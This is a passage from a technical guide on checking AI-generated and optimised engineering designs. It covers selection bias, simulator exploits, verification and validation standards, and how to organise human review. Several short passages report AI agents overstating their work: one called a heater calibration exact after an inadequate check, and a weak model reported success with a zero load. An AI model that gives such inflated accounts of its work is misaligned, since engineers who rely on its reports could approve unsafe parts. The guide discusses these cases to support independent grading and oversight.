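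An engineering team can do the same before its own search by scoring a few designs that ought to fail. For a bracket, these could include a solid block, a bracket with a bolt face missing and one cut in half. If any of them passes, the scoring program has a fault. A program that rejects them all may still have faults, and Ding and Do call their own set of tests "incomplete by construction". One group of tasks had passed their tests even though about a quarter of its tasks had targets that almost any design would meet if it let the whole beam through.

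### How far the best score overstates a design

Selection bias can occur even when the software has no faults. Suppose the true safety factors of a set of candidate designs have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the simulation's errors have a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. Each score is the true value plus an error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.141.

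The best of 10 scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. With a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.141, the best of 1,000 designs therefore scores about 2.0 + 3.24 × 0.141 = 2.46. True differences and errors contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the extra 0.46 is error, and the design's true safety factor is about 2.23.

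*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula:

overestimate = √(*V*(1 − *λ*)) × *m*ₙ

Here *V* is the variance of the errors, and *λ* is the share of the score variance that comes from real differences between designs. In this example, *V* is 0.01 and *λ* is 0.5.

| Designs compared | *m*ₙ | Best score | Its true safety factor | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
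| 10 | 1.54 | 2.22 | 2.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.46 | 2.23 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.54 | 2.27 | 0.27 |

The larger search still finds a better design, but comparing that design's score with a limit is risky. If the brief requires a safety factor of 2.3, the best of 1,000 designs seems to pass with 0.16 to spare. Its true safety factor is expected to be 2.23, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so there is an 84% chance that it fails.

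The bias is worst when the designs are nearly equal. If all 1,000 had a true safety factor of exactly 2.0, the highest score would still be 2.32, and the extra 0.32 would all be error. Designs are nearly equal late in a search, when the loop is making tiny changes to one good design.

If a team knows both spreads, it can correct the score by pulling it back towards the average: 2.0 + 0.5 × (2.46 − 2.0) = 2.23. It can estimate the spreads by running a random sample of designs through a more accurate model. The team can also reassess the winning design with a method whose errors are independent of the first method's. Rerunning the same simulation on the same mesh repeats the error. If the team reassesses the top 50 designs and picks the one with the best new score, some of the bias returns.

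### Searches that move towards the errors

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the set of designs was fixed before anyone scored them. In practice, the scores of different designs often share errors. If every score had the same error, choosing the best design would add no bias, though every score would be wrong by that amount.

An optimiser that searches actively can do much worse than the table suggests, because it proposes new designs near the ones that scored well instead of choosing from a fixed set. If those designs scored well because of an error, the next round will contain more designs that benefit from that error. The optimiser also tends to reach unusual designs, on which the model has been tested least.

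*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that this bias can be arbitrarily large. It constructs a treatment-selection model that is accurate on past data and passes a test on data held back from fitting, yet the treatment the model ranks highest has no benefit. The model's average accuracy is good because the past data contain few cases like the one the optimiser picks.

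*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) let optimisers and AI agents set 38 variables that describe an aircraft wing. A surrogate estimated the ratio of lift to drag in about a second, whereas a flow simulation took an average of 30 processor-core hours. The meshing program could mesh 999 of 1,000 wings from the existing data set. But when an optimiser searched using only the surrogate, only 26% of its 32 top-ranked wings returned a valid score when simulated at medium lift, and none did at low lift. Across all methods, 4,009 of 6,629 simulation requests gave no score, mostly because meshing failed. The surrogate had learned only from simulations that worked, and it often predicted high scores for wings that couldn't be simulated.

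Feedback during the search helped a great deal. When the same kind of optimiser used each simulation result to change its later proposals, the simulation produced a score for 77% of its wings at medium lift. Yang and colleagues point out that a failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing is physically impossible. A failed simulation is also fairly harmless because the engineer can see it, whereas one that runs smoothly on an unusual wing and produces a wrong number gives no warning.

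### Correct answers to the wrong problem

When the set-up is wrong, the solver works properly but the design is optimised for the wrong problem. Suppose an engineer enters the EXCITE bracket's parachute load as 10 metres per second squared instead of 10 g. The force on the 1.35 kg assembly drops from 132 newtons to 13.5, and the calculated safety factor rises almost tenfold. Using a finer mesh or running the same input in another solver would give nearly the same result.

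A simple hand calculation finds the mistake. The forces at the supports must add up to the applied load, so an engineer who expects 132 newtons and sees 13.5 knows something is wrong. The total mass and the approximate deflection are just as easy to check. These checks should start from the written brief, because the input file may already contain the mistake.

Such checks matter more when language models write the set-ups. The weakest model that Starostina and colleagues tested reported success even though the pulling force was zero. *TO-Master* (2026) describes a safeguard for topology optimisation in which the agent states what it has understood, lists the main settings and asks the user to approve them before each critical step. It also reports on the mesh, loads and supports before optimisation starts, and pauses if any tool returns a warning. The user still has to read the settings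 properly, and may start approving them out of habit if the agent asks often.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A design can also have a serious drawback, such as the extra force needed to crimp the stent, even when the simulation's set-up and score are correct.

The solar structures still had this problem after all the exploits were gone. Brenner and colleagues optimised for a single day to keep the example simple, and one of the resulting designs, the "tilted waffle", has partitions that lean 19° to the south, the angle between the noon sun and the vertical in Boston on 21 June. In late December the angle is about 66°, so an owner who wants electricity all year would need a different objective. The simulation also leaves out electrical mismatch, the loss when cells wired together receive different amounts of light, as they often will in structures that shade themselves.

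More accurate simulation doesn't reveal these omissions unless it happens to calculate the missing quantity. Engineers can look for them by comparing the new design with the old one on everything the simulation outputs, including quantities with no specified limit, and asking about anything that got worse. They can also show the design to the people who will make, install and maintain it.

A complete list of requirements can be long. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses between 13 and 51 named checks for each complex task in designing chips that guide light. These include checks on the spacing between parts, electrical connections, temperature and whether the simulation converged.

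### Valid designs that miss their targets

PhysDesignBench (November 2026) found that current agents can often meet such a list of checks without making a device that performs as specified. Its 26 tasks are mostly in photonics, the engineering of devices that control light. Sixteen are open-ended, and 14 of these involve light, heat and electricity together. In the other ten, the agent has to rebuild a published device. An agent normally has two hours and can test its designs up to 30 or 40 times. Momeni and colleagues tested 11 combinations of a language model and agent software.

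A final design is valid if it passes every check. To pass the task, it must also come within 5% of each performance target. Three combinations tied for the best pass rate, 19.2% (five of 26 tasks). Of the 176 designs submitted for the open-ended tasks, 70 were invalid. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent overall, submitted valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks but met the targets on only two. For the ten published-device tasks, all 110 submissions were valid, but no agent met the targets on more than three.

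GPT-6 Astra's tests during the work returned 148 problem reports, but none of its final designs was invalid, so agents can correct faults when a program points them out. Getting good performance requires choosing a better structure, and a list of failed checks helps much less with that. The low pass rate may also be partly due to the tasks. The experts confirmed that every open-ended task has a valid solution, but there may not be one that meets all of the task's targets.

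Many of these designs would have falsely passed if the researchers had relied on the agents' own results. The agents couldn't see or change the grading program, which rebuilt each design and recalculated its performance, ignoring any scores or plots the agent had produced. The researchers had tested this program with deliberately bad submissions, including forged results and short-circuited heaters.

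A team needs several kinds of check. For example, one optical switch design obeyed all the manufacturing rules on widths and spacings, but two of its heaters were each connected to three separate electrical circuits. A wiring check caught the fault.

Agents also overstated how well they had checked their work. One running Gemini 4 Argon called its heater calibration exact after modelling a heater in isolation, although the task had 30 heat sources that affected one another. A language model that reviewed the agents' work found inadequate validation in half of the Gemini runs it examined. The researchers didn't compare its judgements with human reviewers', so the proportion is uncertain.

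The benchmark can miss a simulator exploit because the final grading uses the same kind of simulation that guided the agent. It does enforce some physical limits, for example by rejecting devices that appear to emit more light than they receive, beyond a small numerical tolerance. Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that a passing design may still be hard to make or behave differently in an experiment.

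### A procedure for the finalists

Thorough checks take too long to run on every candidate, so they are best run at the end of a search, on the few designs that people might use. The order below starts with the quickest check.

1. **Rebuild the part.** Generate it again from the design file on a clean system, without reusing any results from the search. It should form a single closed solid with the expected mass. Starostina and colleagues accepted a stent only if two calculations of its volume agreed to within 0.05% and the solid survived being exported and read back in.

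2. **Change the mesh.** Simulate the same design on a new mesh and on a finer one, then compare the change in score with the claimed improvement. The best stent scored 0.1088 after a rebuild with a new mesh and 0.1085 before, a negligible change beside its gain of 0.052. If a stress keeps rising as the mesh gets finer, the original score depended on the mesh.

3. **Perturb the design and the simulation.** Alter the main dimensions by their manufacturing tolerances, move the artificial supports slightly and change numerical settings such as the spacing of rays. A sound design should lose little. A solar structure that relies on gaps of less than a millimetre should lose most of its advantage when the gaps widen. If the simulation uses random numbers, change those too. When Ding and Do simulated 230 passing designs again with three new sets of random numbers, only 80% passed all three times.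 Most of the failures were designs close to the limit.

4. **Use an independent solver.** Choose software that works in a different way, and have someone else enter the loads and supports from the written brief. Importing the original input file would carry over any mistake in the set-up.

5. **Inspect the extremes.** Look at the thinnest features, the most strained elements, the variables at the ends of their ranges and any sudden jump in the score during the search. Compare the result with a physical limit, such as the energy available. This is also the time to compare everything else the simulation reports with the old design.

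6. **Run the held-out check.** Assess the finalists with a more complete model or a test that played no part in the search. If the team uses the result to improve the design, that check has become part of the loop, and the improved design needs a new one.

For the stent, one rebuild with a new mesh takes two hours, three perturbed versions take six, and the fuller model took 39 hours for the agent's pilot design. At that rate, three finalists would need about 141 hours, or six days on one computer, plus the time for the independent solver. That is nearly five times the 30 hours of simulation in the search. With three computers, the checks would take about two days.

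When a finalist fails, the team should find out why before turning to the runner-up, because designs from the same search often share a fault. The team can then add the failed design to the set of designs that the scoring program must reject before each new search. Otherwise, the same exploit can return when someone updates the simulator or rewrites a rule.

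## Showing how far the simulation can be trusted

The checks on finalists can show that a design's score doesn't depend on one mesh or one solver. A reviewer also needs to know how well the simulation predicts real parts of this kind, and which new designs the evidence for its accuracy covers. Engineers set this out in a credibility assessment, which starts with the model's purpose and the consequences of a wrong answer, and ends with the people who produced the result and the records that support it.

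Most of the guidance for structural parts comes from three bodies. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) covers any model that supports NASA's decisions. *Modelling & Simulation* (CM-S-014, 2020), a memorandum from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), deals with simulations of large aeroplane structures. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a family of standards on verification and validation (V&V).

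| Document | Subject | What it asks for | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-STD-7009B | All models and simulations | 43 requirements, mostly for records, and 11 ratings from 0 to 4 | Only where a programme or contract adopts it |
| EASA CM-S-014 | Structures of large aeroplanes | Evidence on verification, validation, errors, extrapolation, staff and records | No |
| ASME V&V 10 | Solid mechanics | A validation plan that starts from the intended use and works up from simple parts to assemblies | Only where a contract or regulator adopts it |
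| ASME V&V 20 | Fluid flow and heat transfer | A calculated uncertainty for each comparison with a test | As above |
| ASME V&V 40 | Medical devices | Evidence in proportion to the risk of a wrong decision | As above |

The EASA memorandum is still a draft. Its public consultation closed in August 2020, but EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*, revised in December 2025, lists it as under review. Newer documents don't replace it. SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) excludes structural design. A draft European aerospace standard, *Verification and validation of numerical models and simulations*, links its recommendations to how critical the simulation is, but its public enquiry closed only in August 2025.

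### Intended use and the cost of an error

NASA wants a written statement of what the model represents, its intended validation range, the expected results and the decision they will inform. For the EXCITE bracket, it might read: "Predict the lowest natural frequency of machined aluminium brackets of about 0.2 kg, to decide which ones to make for a vibration test." This statement doesn't cover using the same model to decide whether a printed bracket is strong enough to fly.

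The next step is to determine how much evidence the decision needs. NASA suggests rating how serious a wrong decision would be and how much the model influences the decision, each on a five-point scale. In the table, "full" means the whole standard should apply, "discretion" means managers and NASA's technical authority decide whether it should, and a dash means there is no strong reason to apply it.

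| Evidence for the decision | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: only the model | – | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| 4: mainly the model | – | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| 3: model and tests about equally | – | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| 2: mainly tests | – | – | – | Discretion | Discretion |
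| 1: almost entirely tests | – | – | – | – | Discretion |

NASA classes any irrecoverable loss of flight hardware as catastrophic, which would include a bracket failure that destroyed the mirror assembly. Before anyone makes a new bracket, the only test evidence comes from earlier ones, so the model's influence is 4 and the full standard applies. Thorough tests of the new bracket would lower the influence to 2 or 1, and applying the standard would then be discretionary. New designs from a loop always start in the top rows because nobody has tested them. Companies use similar schemes, and prostep ivip's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025) includes an example from Bosch.

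### Checking the code

Code verification tests the software on problems with known answers. EASA regards order-of-accuracy tests, which check whether the error shrinks at the theoretical rate as the elements get smaller, as among the most rigorous. For a second-order method, halving the element size should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the program probably contains a mistake, even if its answers look reasonable. Where no exact answer exists, programmers can choose a solution first, work out the load that would produce it and check whether the program recovers it.

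Each version of the code needs these tests only once. Most companies buy their solver and rely on its developer to run them. EASA doesn't approve simulation software, but it expects developers to supply their test evidence on request. Users still have to check that the software suits the problem and that a new version reproduces earlier results.

EASA expects a company to verify the programs and scripts it writes itself. A design loop has many of these, including the code that builds the solid, prepares the mesh, extracts the strains and calculates the score. A fault in any of them can affect every design. Analysis code that an AI agent writes during a search also needs testing before anyone uses its results as evidence.

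### A mesh convergence check

Correct software can still give an inaccurate answer on a coarse mesh. Suppose an engineer simulates a bracket on three meshes, halving the element size each time, and gets peak stresses of 180, 190 and 194 megapascals. The first refinement adds 10 and the second adds 4, so the changes are shrinking by a factor of 2.5. The observed order of convergence, *p*, expresses this factor as a power of two:

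*p* = ln(10/4) / ln 2 ≈ 1.32

If the pattern continues, further refinements will add 1.6, then 0.64, then 0.26 and so on. The sum of all these additions gives the stress on an infinitely fine mesh:

194 + 4/(2.5 − 1) ≈ 196.7 megapascals

The grid convergence index turns the remaining difference into an error estimate, with a customary safety factor of 1.25 for studies with three meshes:

1.25 × (4/194) / (2.5 − 1) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%

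The engineer can therefore report 194 ± 3.3 megapascals, where the 3.3 is the approximate numerical error. If the three results had been 180, 190 and 200, the changes wouldn't be shrinking and there would be no value to extrapolate to. This often happens at a sharp internal corner, where the simplest theory predicts infinite stress. The engineer then has to model the real rounded corner, or judge the part by something other than the peak stress.

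This check takes a lot of computing time in three dimensions, because halving the element size multiplies the number of elements by eight. The stent's 37,000 elements would become about 300,000, and 2.4 million after a second halving. Even if computing time rose only in proportion to the number of elements, the two-hour simulation would take 16 hours and then more than five days. A loop can't run this check on every candidate, so engineers usually study the mesh on the original design, keep the same mesh settings during the search and repeat the study on the shortlisted designs.

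The index of 1.7% covers only the error from the mesh. Suppose the real load is 30% higher than the one in the input file. In a linear simulation every stress rises by 30%, so the correct load would give 234, 247 and 252.2 megapascals, with the same order of convergence and the same index. An engineer who used the wrong load would report a peak of about 197 megapascals with a small numerical error, while the peak in the real part would be about 256 megapascals.

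Wrong material data can go undetected in the same way. If the data sheet gives a yield strength of 250 megapascals, the bracket appears to have a safety factor of 1.27. If the printed metal actually yields at 200 megapascals, the safety factor is 1.02. The simulated stress is the same either way, so refining the mesh would not reveal the error.

### The Sleipner A platform

The concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord in 1991 during a test of its ballast system. The base had 24 large round cells, with small three-sided spaces called tricells where they met. As the base went deeper, the water pressure on the tricell walls rose until one failed at a depth of about 65 metres.

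Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* reports the findings of an investigation by Statoil, the platform's operator. The engineers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements, but the mesh was too crude around the tricells. The calculated shear forces there, which act across the thickness of a wall, were only 53% of the correct values.

The mesh was one of three errors that Statoil found. The engineers had also arranged the steel reinforcement poorly in the corners of the tricells and hadn't designed the tricell joint separately from the ordinary walls. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that the wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel loops that resist shear, because the calculated shear was so low. The wall could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher up, or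 if certain other bars had been about half a metre longer.

The builder, Norwegian Contractors, reached the same main conclusion in its own investigation and confirmed the causes with full-scale tests of eight sections, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). A more careful finite-element analysis after the accident predicted failure at 62 metres, within 5% of the actual depth. The engineers could have predicted the failure with this method if they had used a suitable mesh.

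The obvious check was a finer mesh at the joints. *NBC Number 06* (2016), from NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, makes this check an exercise in refining a model of one tricell. A hand calculation using the water depth and the wall's span could also have revealed an error of almost a factor of two, because the shear forces at the two ends of a wall under even pressure must add up to the total water load.

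### Comparing predictions with measurements

Validation tests whether the equations, loads and material data describe the real part well enough. EASA recommends starting with small material samples and working up through joints and components to large structures. If a whole wing bends more than predicted, the cause could be almost anywhere in the model, but earlier tests of its materials and joints narrow the search.

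EASA gives 5% for deformations and 10% for stresses and strains as commonly accepted differences between simulation and test. It says 10% could also be acceptable for natural frequencies, and that none of these figures is a hard limit. It wants analysts to finish their predictions before they see the test results, so that nobody adjusts the model to match. A design loop makes this easy because it can save and date every prediction before anyone makes the part.

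By these figures, the EXCITE simulation predicted frequency well but greatly underestimated the brackets' strength. Each output of a model therefore needs its own validation. The strength errors were on the safe side, but they still need an explanation, because without one engineers can't tell whether the next error will also be on the safe side. IFASD's *Additional information and links*, notes to an EASA talk at a 2026 aeroelasticity conference, repeats the advice to identify the reasons whenever test and analysis disagree.

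A good match is only as informative as the measurement. Suppose the bracket's simulated stress is 194 megapascals and a strain gauge implies 205. The difference is −11, or about 5%, which is inside EASA's 10%. ASME V&V 20 combines the uncertainties on both sides of the comparison. If their standard deviations are 1.7 for the mesh, 5.8 for the applied load and 5 for the gauge, then

combined uncertainty = √(1.7² + 5.8² + 5²) ≈ 7.8 megapascals

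The model's own error is therefore about −11 ± 16 megapascals, using two standard deviations. The model could be almost exactly right or could underestimate the stress by as much as 27 megapascals. A less accurate gauge would widen this range and make it easier to claim that the simulation agrees with the test. Teams can avoid this by deciding before the test how large an error they can tolerate, then choosing instruments that can detect it.

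### What the 0 to 4 ratings mean

NASA rates five aspects of a model's development and six of its use. The middle column of the table summarises the levels for validation, and the last column applies them to a newly generated bracket.

| Rating | Evidence | For a new bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not enough | A simulation with no recorded checks |
| 1 | A clear purpose and a suitable choice of physics | Experts have reviewed the model, but nobody has tested a bracket |
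| 2 | Agreement with tests of a similar system, for some important outputs | Earlier brackets matched their predictions |
| 3 | Agreement with tests of the real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs | The new bracket matched in both vibration and strength tests |
| 4 | Agreement in the real environment over the full operating range, for all outputs | Instruments on the bracket matched the model throughout its flights |

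The EXCITE brackets would probably get a 2 if both frequency and strength mattered to the decision. The engineers tested the real brackets, but a 3 requires agreement on every important output.

Each project chooses the levels it needs and reports any shortfall, because NASA sets no pass mark. NASA also advises against combining ratings, since a model rated 4 for technical review and 0 for validation would have a misleading average of 2. The simulation software company ESRD describes the ratings as assessments of "process maturity". A manager can use them to see how thoroughly people checked a model, but a 3 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage error.

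### Uncertainty and safety factors

EASA distinguishes natural variation from lack of knowledge. Yield strength varies naturally between batches of metal, and a team can measure that variation. If nobody has measured the hardest parachute opening, the uncertainty about it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more flights could reduce it.

A report that gives only the chance of failure from random variation can leave out the most important uncertainty. For the bracket, that is the average load. The peak stress is 196.7 megapascals, and the yield strength averages 250 with a standard deviation of 10. If the load varies with a standard deviation of 8%, the stress has a standard deviation of about 16. The margin of 53 is then almost three combined standard deviations, and the bracket has a 0.2% chance of yielding. But if the average load is actually 20% higher than the engineers believe, the chance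 is about 26%.

EASA's 2020 draft says calculations of this kind are mostly confined to research. Companies usually cover uncertainty with safety factors, cautious assumptions and tests of how the result changes when they vary the main inputs. EASA accepts this, but expects anyone who wants to remove some of the caution to examine uncertainty more closely. Generative design often removes some of it by cutting spare metal that might have protected the part from a load nobody listed.

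NASA allows a team to report uncertainty as a number or a description, or to state that it has no estimate. It also rates how many inputs the team has varied to see their effect, and the top rating requires more than half, including all the most important. The stent has 1650 dimensions, so varying half of them, with one two-hour simulation each, would take more than two months. The agent's better designs used only 27 to 40 distinct numbers, and varying half of those would take 28 to 40 hours.

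### Beyond the tested range

In the easiest of the three situations EASA describes, the new case lies inside the validation domain. For example, a manufacturer tests an aircraft structure under its most severe loads and uses the validated model for the milder ones. In the hardest, the new case lies well outside the domain, as when a model validated for birds striking metal has to predict a strike on a composite. The model then needs new tests and probably new physics.

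The hardest case to judge is a partial overlap, such as a modest weight increase to an approved aircraft. EASA has no formula for deciding when two designs are similar enough. It calls this a matter of engineering judgement and encourages companies to agree the answer with the agency early.

NASA permits the use of a simulation outside its validation domain but requires a warning on the results. The warning must state which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and the likely effect. In the Tosca run on the stent, it could have read: "The material data end at a strain of 0.18. The highest strain is 0.47, so the stress there is unreliable." A loop can produce the first two parts automatically, but an engineer usually has to assess the effect.

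### Staff and records

EASA warns that inexperienced analysts can easily produce "seemingly correct results" with modern software. It expects companies to define the training, experience and supervision that each task needs. NASA requires any report to decision-makers to include the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model.

Even qualified people can get different results. Sixteen European laboratories each tested two loaded steel beams in a furnace in 2014. According to *Uncertainties in fire resistance*, the beams carried their load for an average of 31 minutes 37 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 minute 47 seconds. About 95% of such results would fall between 28 and 35 minutes.

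In a parallel study with the Swedish research institute RISE, then called SP, twelve groups calculated how the same kind of beam would behave. They first worked without the steel's measured temperatures, then refined their models once they had them. Their results varied. *Uncertainties in fire resistance* points out that almost every group may have used its own combination of method, software and assumptions. Fire laboratories need accreditation to run the test, but the people doing the calculations had no equivalent requirement.

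A design loop usually scores every design with one person's set-up, so this kind of variation does not show up in the results. The scores may agree closely and still all be affected by that person's mistakes. Asking a second analyst to model a finalist from the written brief gives some idea of how much the result depends on the analyst.

EASA's measures of competence, such as education and years of experience, don't apply to AI agents. A more useful measure is an agent's record on problems with known answers, such as the simple bar that Starostina and colleagues used. A team can run such a test on the kind of part it designs and repeat it whenever the language model changes.

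The records should allow someone else to reproduce the result. NASA's list includes the inputs and their sources, the units, the assumptions, known faults and any warnings from the software. EASA expects manufacturers to keep the relevant data for as long as the design is in service, which can be decades. They may have to store old computers and software too. The company that hosts an AI agent's language model may withdraw it, so the team should save every design file and script the agent wrote. Others can then rerun the simulation without the agent.

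### One validation for a family of shapes

Validating the simulation separately for every design would make the design loop much slower. One validation can cover many shapes if the same physics governs them. A model that accurately predicts the natural frequencies of several machined brackets should also work for another machined bracket in the same alloy with similar joints and wall thicknesses. It may fail for a printed bracket of the same shape because the material is different.

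Checking each dimension against its tested range is a natural start, but it can miss untested combinations. Suppose engineers have tested brackets with three kinds of rib:

| Rib | Thickness | Length | Length ÷ thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 2 mm | 20 mm | 10 |
| Tested | 4 mm | 50 mm | 12.5 |
| Tested | 6 mm | 80 mm | 13.3 |
| New design | 2 mm | 80 mm | 40 |

The new rib is no thinner than the thinnest tested rib and no longer than the longest, so it passes both range checks. But its ratio of length to thickness is three times that of the most slender tested rib. The stress at which a slender rib buckles falls with the square of this ratio, so if the ends are held the same way, the new rib would buckle at about a ninth of the stress that buckles the most slender tested rib. If the simulation calculates only stress and ignores buckling, the new rib may still get a good score.

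Adding more dimensions to the comparison would make the loop flag nearly every design, because with 1650 dimensions almost any new stent will differ in some way from the handful tested. A better approach is to monitor a few quantities that determine which physics matters, such as slenderness, the highest strain, the smallest gap between surfaces and the ratio of wall thickness to element size. An engineer has to choose these for each family of parts. The loop can then calculate them for every candidate and flag any candidate outside the tested range.

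These checks work only for effects that the model can represent, and the stent's reduced model cannot represent crimping. Engineers still need to examine some designs with a fuller model, particularly designs unlike those they have tested.

EASA warns that several minor changes may together call for new validation. If each of 15 rounds makes a strut 2% longer, the final strut is about 35% longer than the original. The loop should therefore compare each candidate with the nearest tested design as well as the previous candidate.

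EASA also suggests a threshold on the results, such as testing any design that exceeds 80% of the allowable strain. In a loop, nearly every shortlisted design may exceed that threshold, because optimisers tend to produce designs close to the limits set for them. A team could instead set the loop's strain limit at 80% of the allowable value, which would make the parts somewhat heavier but leave the remaining 20% as a margin for errors in the model.

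### Validating a surrogate

A surrogate needs to be checked against the simulation that produced its training data, and that simulation needs to be checked against reality. NASA accepts a more detailed model as the reference for a surrogate, but only if that model meets the conditions for the same rating. If the simulation has a validation rating of 2, a surrogate trained on it can therefore get no more than a 2, even if it reproduces the simulation perfectly.

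The surrogate's error also combines with the simulation's. If the surrogate is within 5% of the simulation and the simulation is within 10% of the tests, the total error could be slightly over 15%. It would typically be nearer 11% if the two errors were independent, but a search favours designs for which both errors make the design look better than it is. The team should therefore measure the surrogate's error on high-scoring designs from the search as well as on a random sample.

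A new design also has to lie within both the range of shapes the surrogate was trained on and the range over which the simulation has been checked against physical tests. A surrogate can be trained on thousands of simulated shapes, many of them unlike anything engineers have tested. It may predict the simulation's results well for all of these shapes, but the simulation may be wrong for some of them. In 2026 NASA updated the handbook that accompanies its standard, adding guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

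Retraining the surrogate creates a new version of it, much like an update to a commercial solver. The team can keep a fixed set of reference designs, including some that engineers have physically tested, and score them again after each retraining. If any score changes by more than the surrogate's stated error, the team should find out why before using the new version in the loop.

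## Organising human review when designs arrive faster than people can check them

The CAD agents that Berger and colleagues tested took 29 seconds per iteration, so one set of them running 24 hours a day would make about 3,000 designs daily. If an engineer takes two hours to review a design, and so reviews four in a working day, keeping up would require about 745 engineers. The assumed two hours is probably generous for a simple bracket and far too short for a stent. Finished designs took 2.5 to 6 iterations each, so reviewing only those would still mean about 500 to 1,200 designs a day, enough work for 125 to 300 engineers.

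Faster reviews don't close the gap between generating designs and checking them. *InstructMesh* (2026) describes software for repairing AI-generated 3D models. The generator took about 32 seconds per model, while people had up to ten minutes to find and repair the flaws in each. Even at ten minutes a design, a reviewer can check only 48 in an eight-hour day. The stent loop is easier to keep up with, since one reviewer could check its 14 designs in three and a half days.

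A team could instead review a random sample of four designs a day. This would give a rough picture of the typical design, but the company will make the one with the best score. If that design got its score by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, a random sample of four from the day's 3,000 designs has about a 1 in 750 chance of including it.

Automated screening can check every design, but only for faults that someone has written a test for. The easiest test is whether the simulation runs. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), language models wrote simulations of mechanical systems. On average, the eight best publicly downloadable models produced no working simulation for 9.9% of tasks, and for another 17.1% they produced one that ran but contained a hard-to-detect physical error. Rejecting the failed runs would remove just over a third of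 the faulty simulations. Software testers have a similar problem. According to studies cited in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026), automated test generation is often more efficient than manual work, but experienced engineers' tests are better at finding naturally occurring faults.

Screening is more useful when people have tested the screening program first. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes agents that design structures to meet building codes. The developers first ran the calculation program on ten standard beams, trusses and frames, and its errors were below 1% for the simple beams and below 2–3% for the others. After testing the program once, they could use it on every design.

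Reviewers' time is therefore best spent on the problem statement, the models and the rule that selects the finalists, because these affect every design. The rest should go to the finalists. If a team spent eight hours each on the problem statement and the models, four on the selection rule and two on each of three finalists, the review would take 26 hours whether the loop had made 14 designs or 3,000. Better agents may send fewer bad designs to reviewers, but *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra on six kinds of CAD task, concludes that professional verification is still necessary.

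### Four points at which people decide

The table shows one workable arrangement.

| Review point | Who reviews | What they must see | What they can refuse | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | A product engineer, an analyst, and someone who makes or fits the part | The brief, objective, limits, load cases, models and selection rule | The start of the search | They did not write the set-up |
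| When the objective or limits change | The same people | The old and new wording, the reason, and the results affected | The change, or any further use of old scores | They did not ask for the change |
| When the loop has chosen finalists | A second analyst and a product engineer | All simulation outputs and warnings, and the best designs that the rule rejected | One finalist or all of them | They work from the brief, with their own calculation |
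| At release to manufacture | A named engineer with authority over release | The exact version, the test results and any open objections | Release | They do not answer to the manager whose schedule depends on it |

Omissions waste the least work when reviewers find them before the search begins. Someone who crimps stents onto balloons could have asked for a limit on crimping force, or at least an early check of it, before the first simulation.

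Teams are most tempted to change a limit when a good design has narrowly missed it. Reviewers should see the design that prompted the request and ask whether they would have accepted the new limit at the start. They can also approve a bounded change in advance, so the loop doesn't have to wait for a meeting. *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that designs small rocket thrust chambers, where an engine's propellants burn. Before the search, an engineer agreed that the agent could use a more fuel-rich mixture if it found no workable cooling design, provided the chamber pressure stayed the same. At the mixture with the best theoretical performance, none of the 74 cooling designs the agent tried met every limit. It switched to a richer mixture, and 8 of the next 70 designs met every limit. The agent had no general permission to change the pressure or the safety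 limits.

Reviewers of finalists need more than a list of passed checks. In the thrust chamber that He and colleagues selected, the top plate has a peak stress of 254 megapascals and a yield strength of about 350, which gives a margin of 1.38 against a required minimum of 1.2. However, the 254 is the highest stress along one chosen line across the plate, so higher local peaks elsewhere could not fail the design. The cooling walls, made of the same alloy, had to meet an allowable stress of 120 megapascals, less than half the plate's peak stress. A lower limit is sensible for the walls because they reach 725 kelvin, while the plate stays below 400. But a reviewer who saw only that the plate passed with a margin of 1.38 would not know to ask about the choice of line or the difference in limits.

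A second reviewer adds little if they rely on the same information as the first. If two reviewers each catch 80% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. But a wrong load in a shared simulation report can mislead both of them, so the second analyst works from the brief. At release, it matters more that the engineer who signs is not responsible for the schedule. That engineer may also have a legal duty.

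### Tying each approval to a version

An approval applies only to the design and models that the reviewers saw. Freezing the models during a review keeps a digital twin from changing them, but the design loop may still thin a rib and save the new design under the same file name. Each approval should therefore list the versions of the design, the inputs, the models and the scoring program.

RocketAgent automates much of this record-keeping. It keeps a register of the accepted requirements, values, files and decisions, and of which results depend on which inputs. When an engineer accepts a change, the software works through four steps:

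1. It finds every result that used the old value directly.
2. It follows the recorded links to results that depended on those results.
3. It marks all of them as stale, which means that nobody should use them until someone repeats the analysis.
4. It lists the analyses to repeat, in order.

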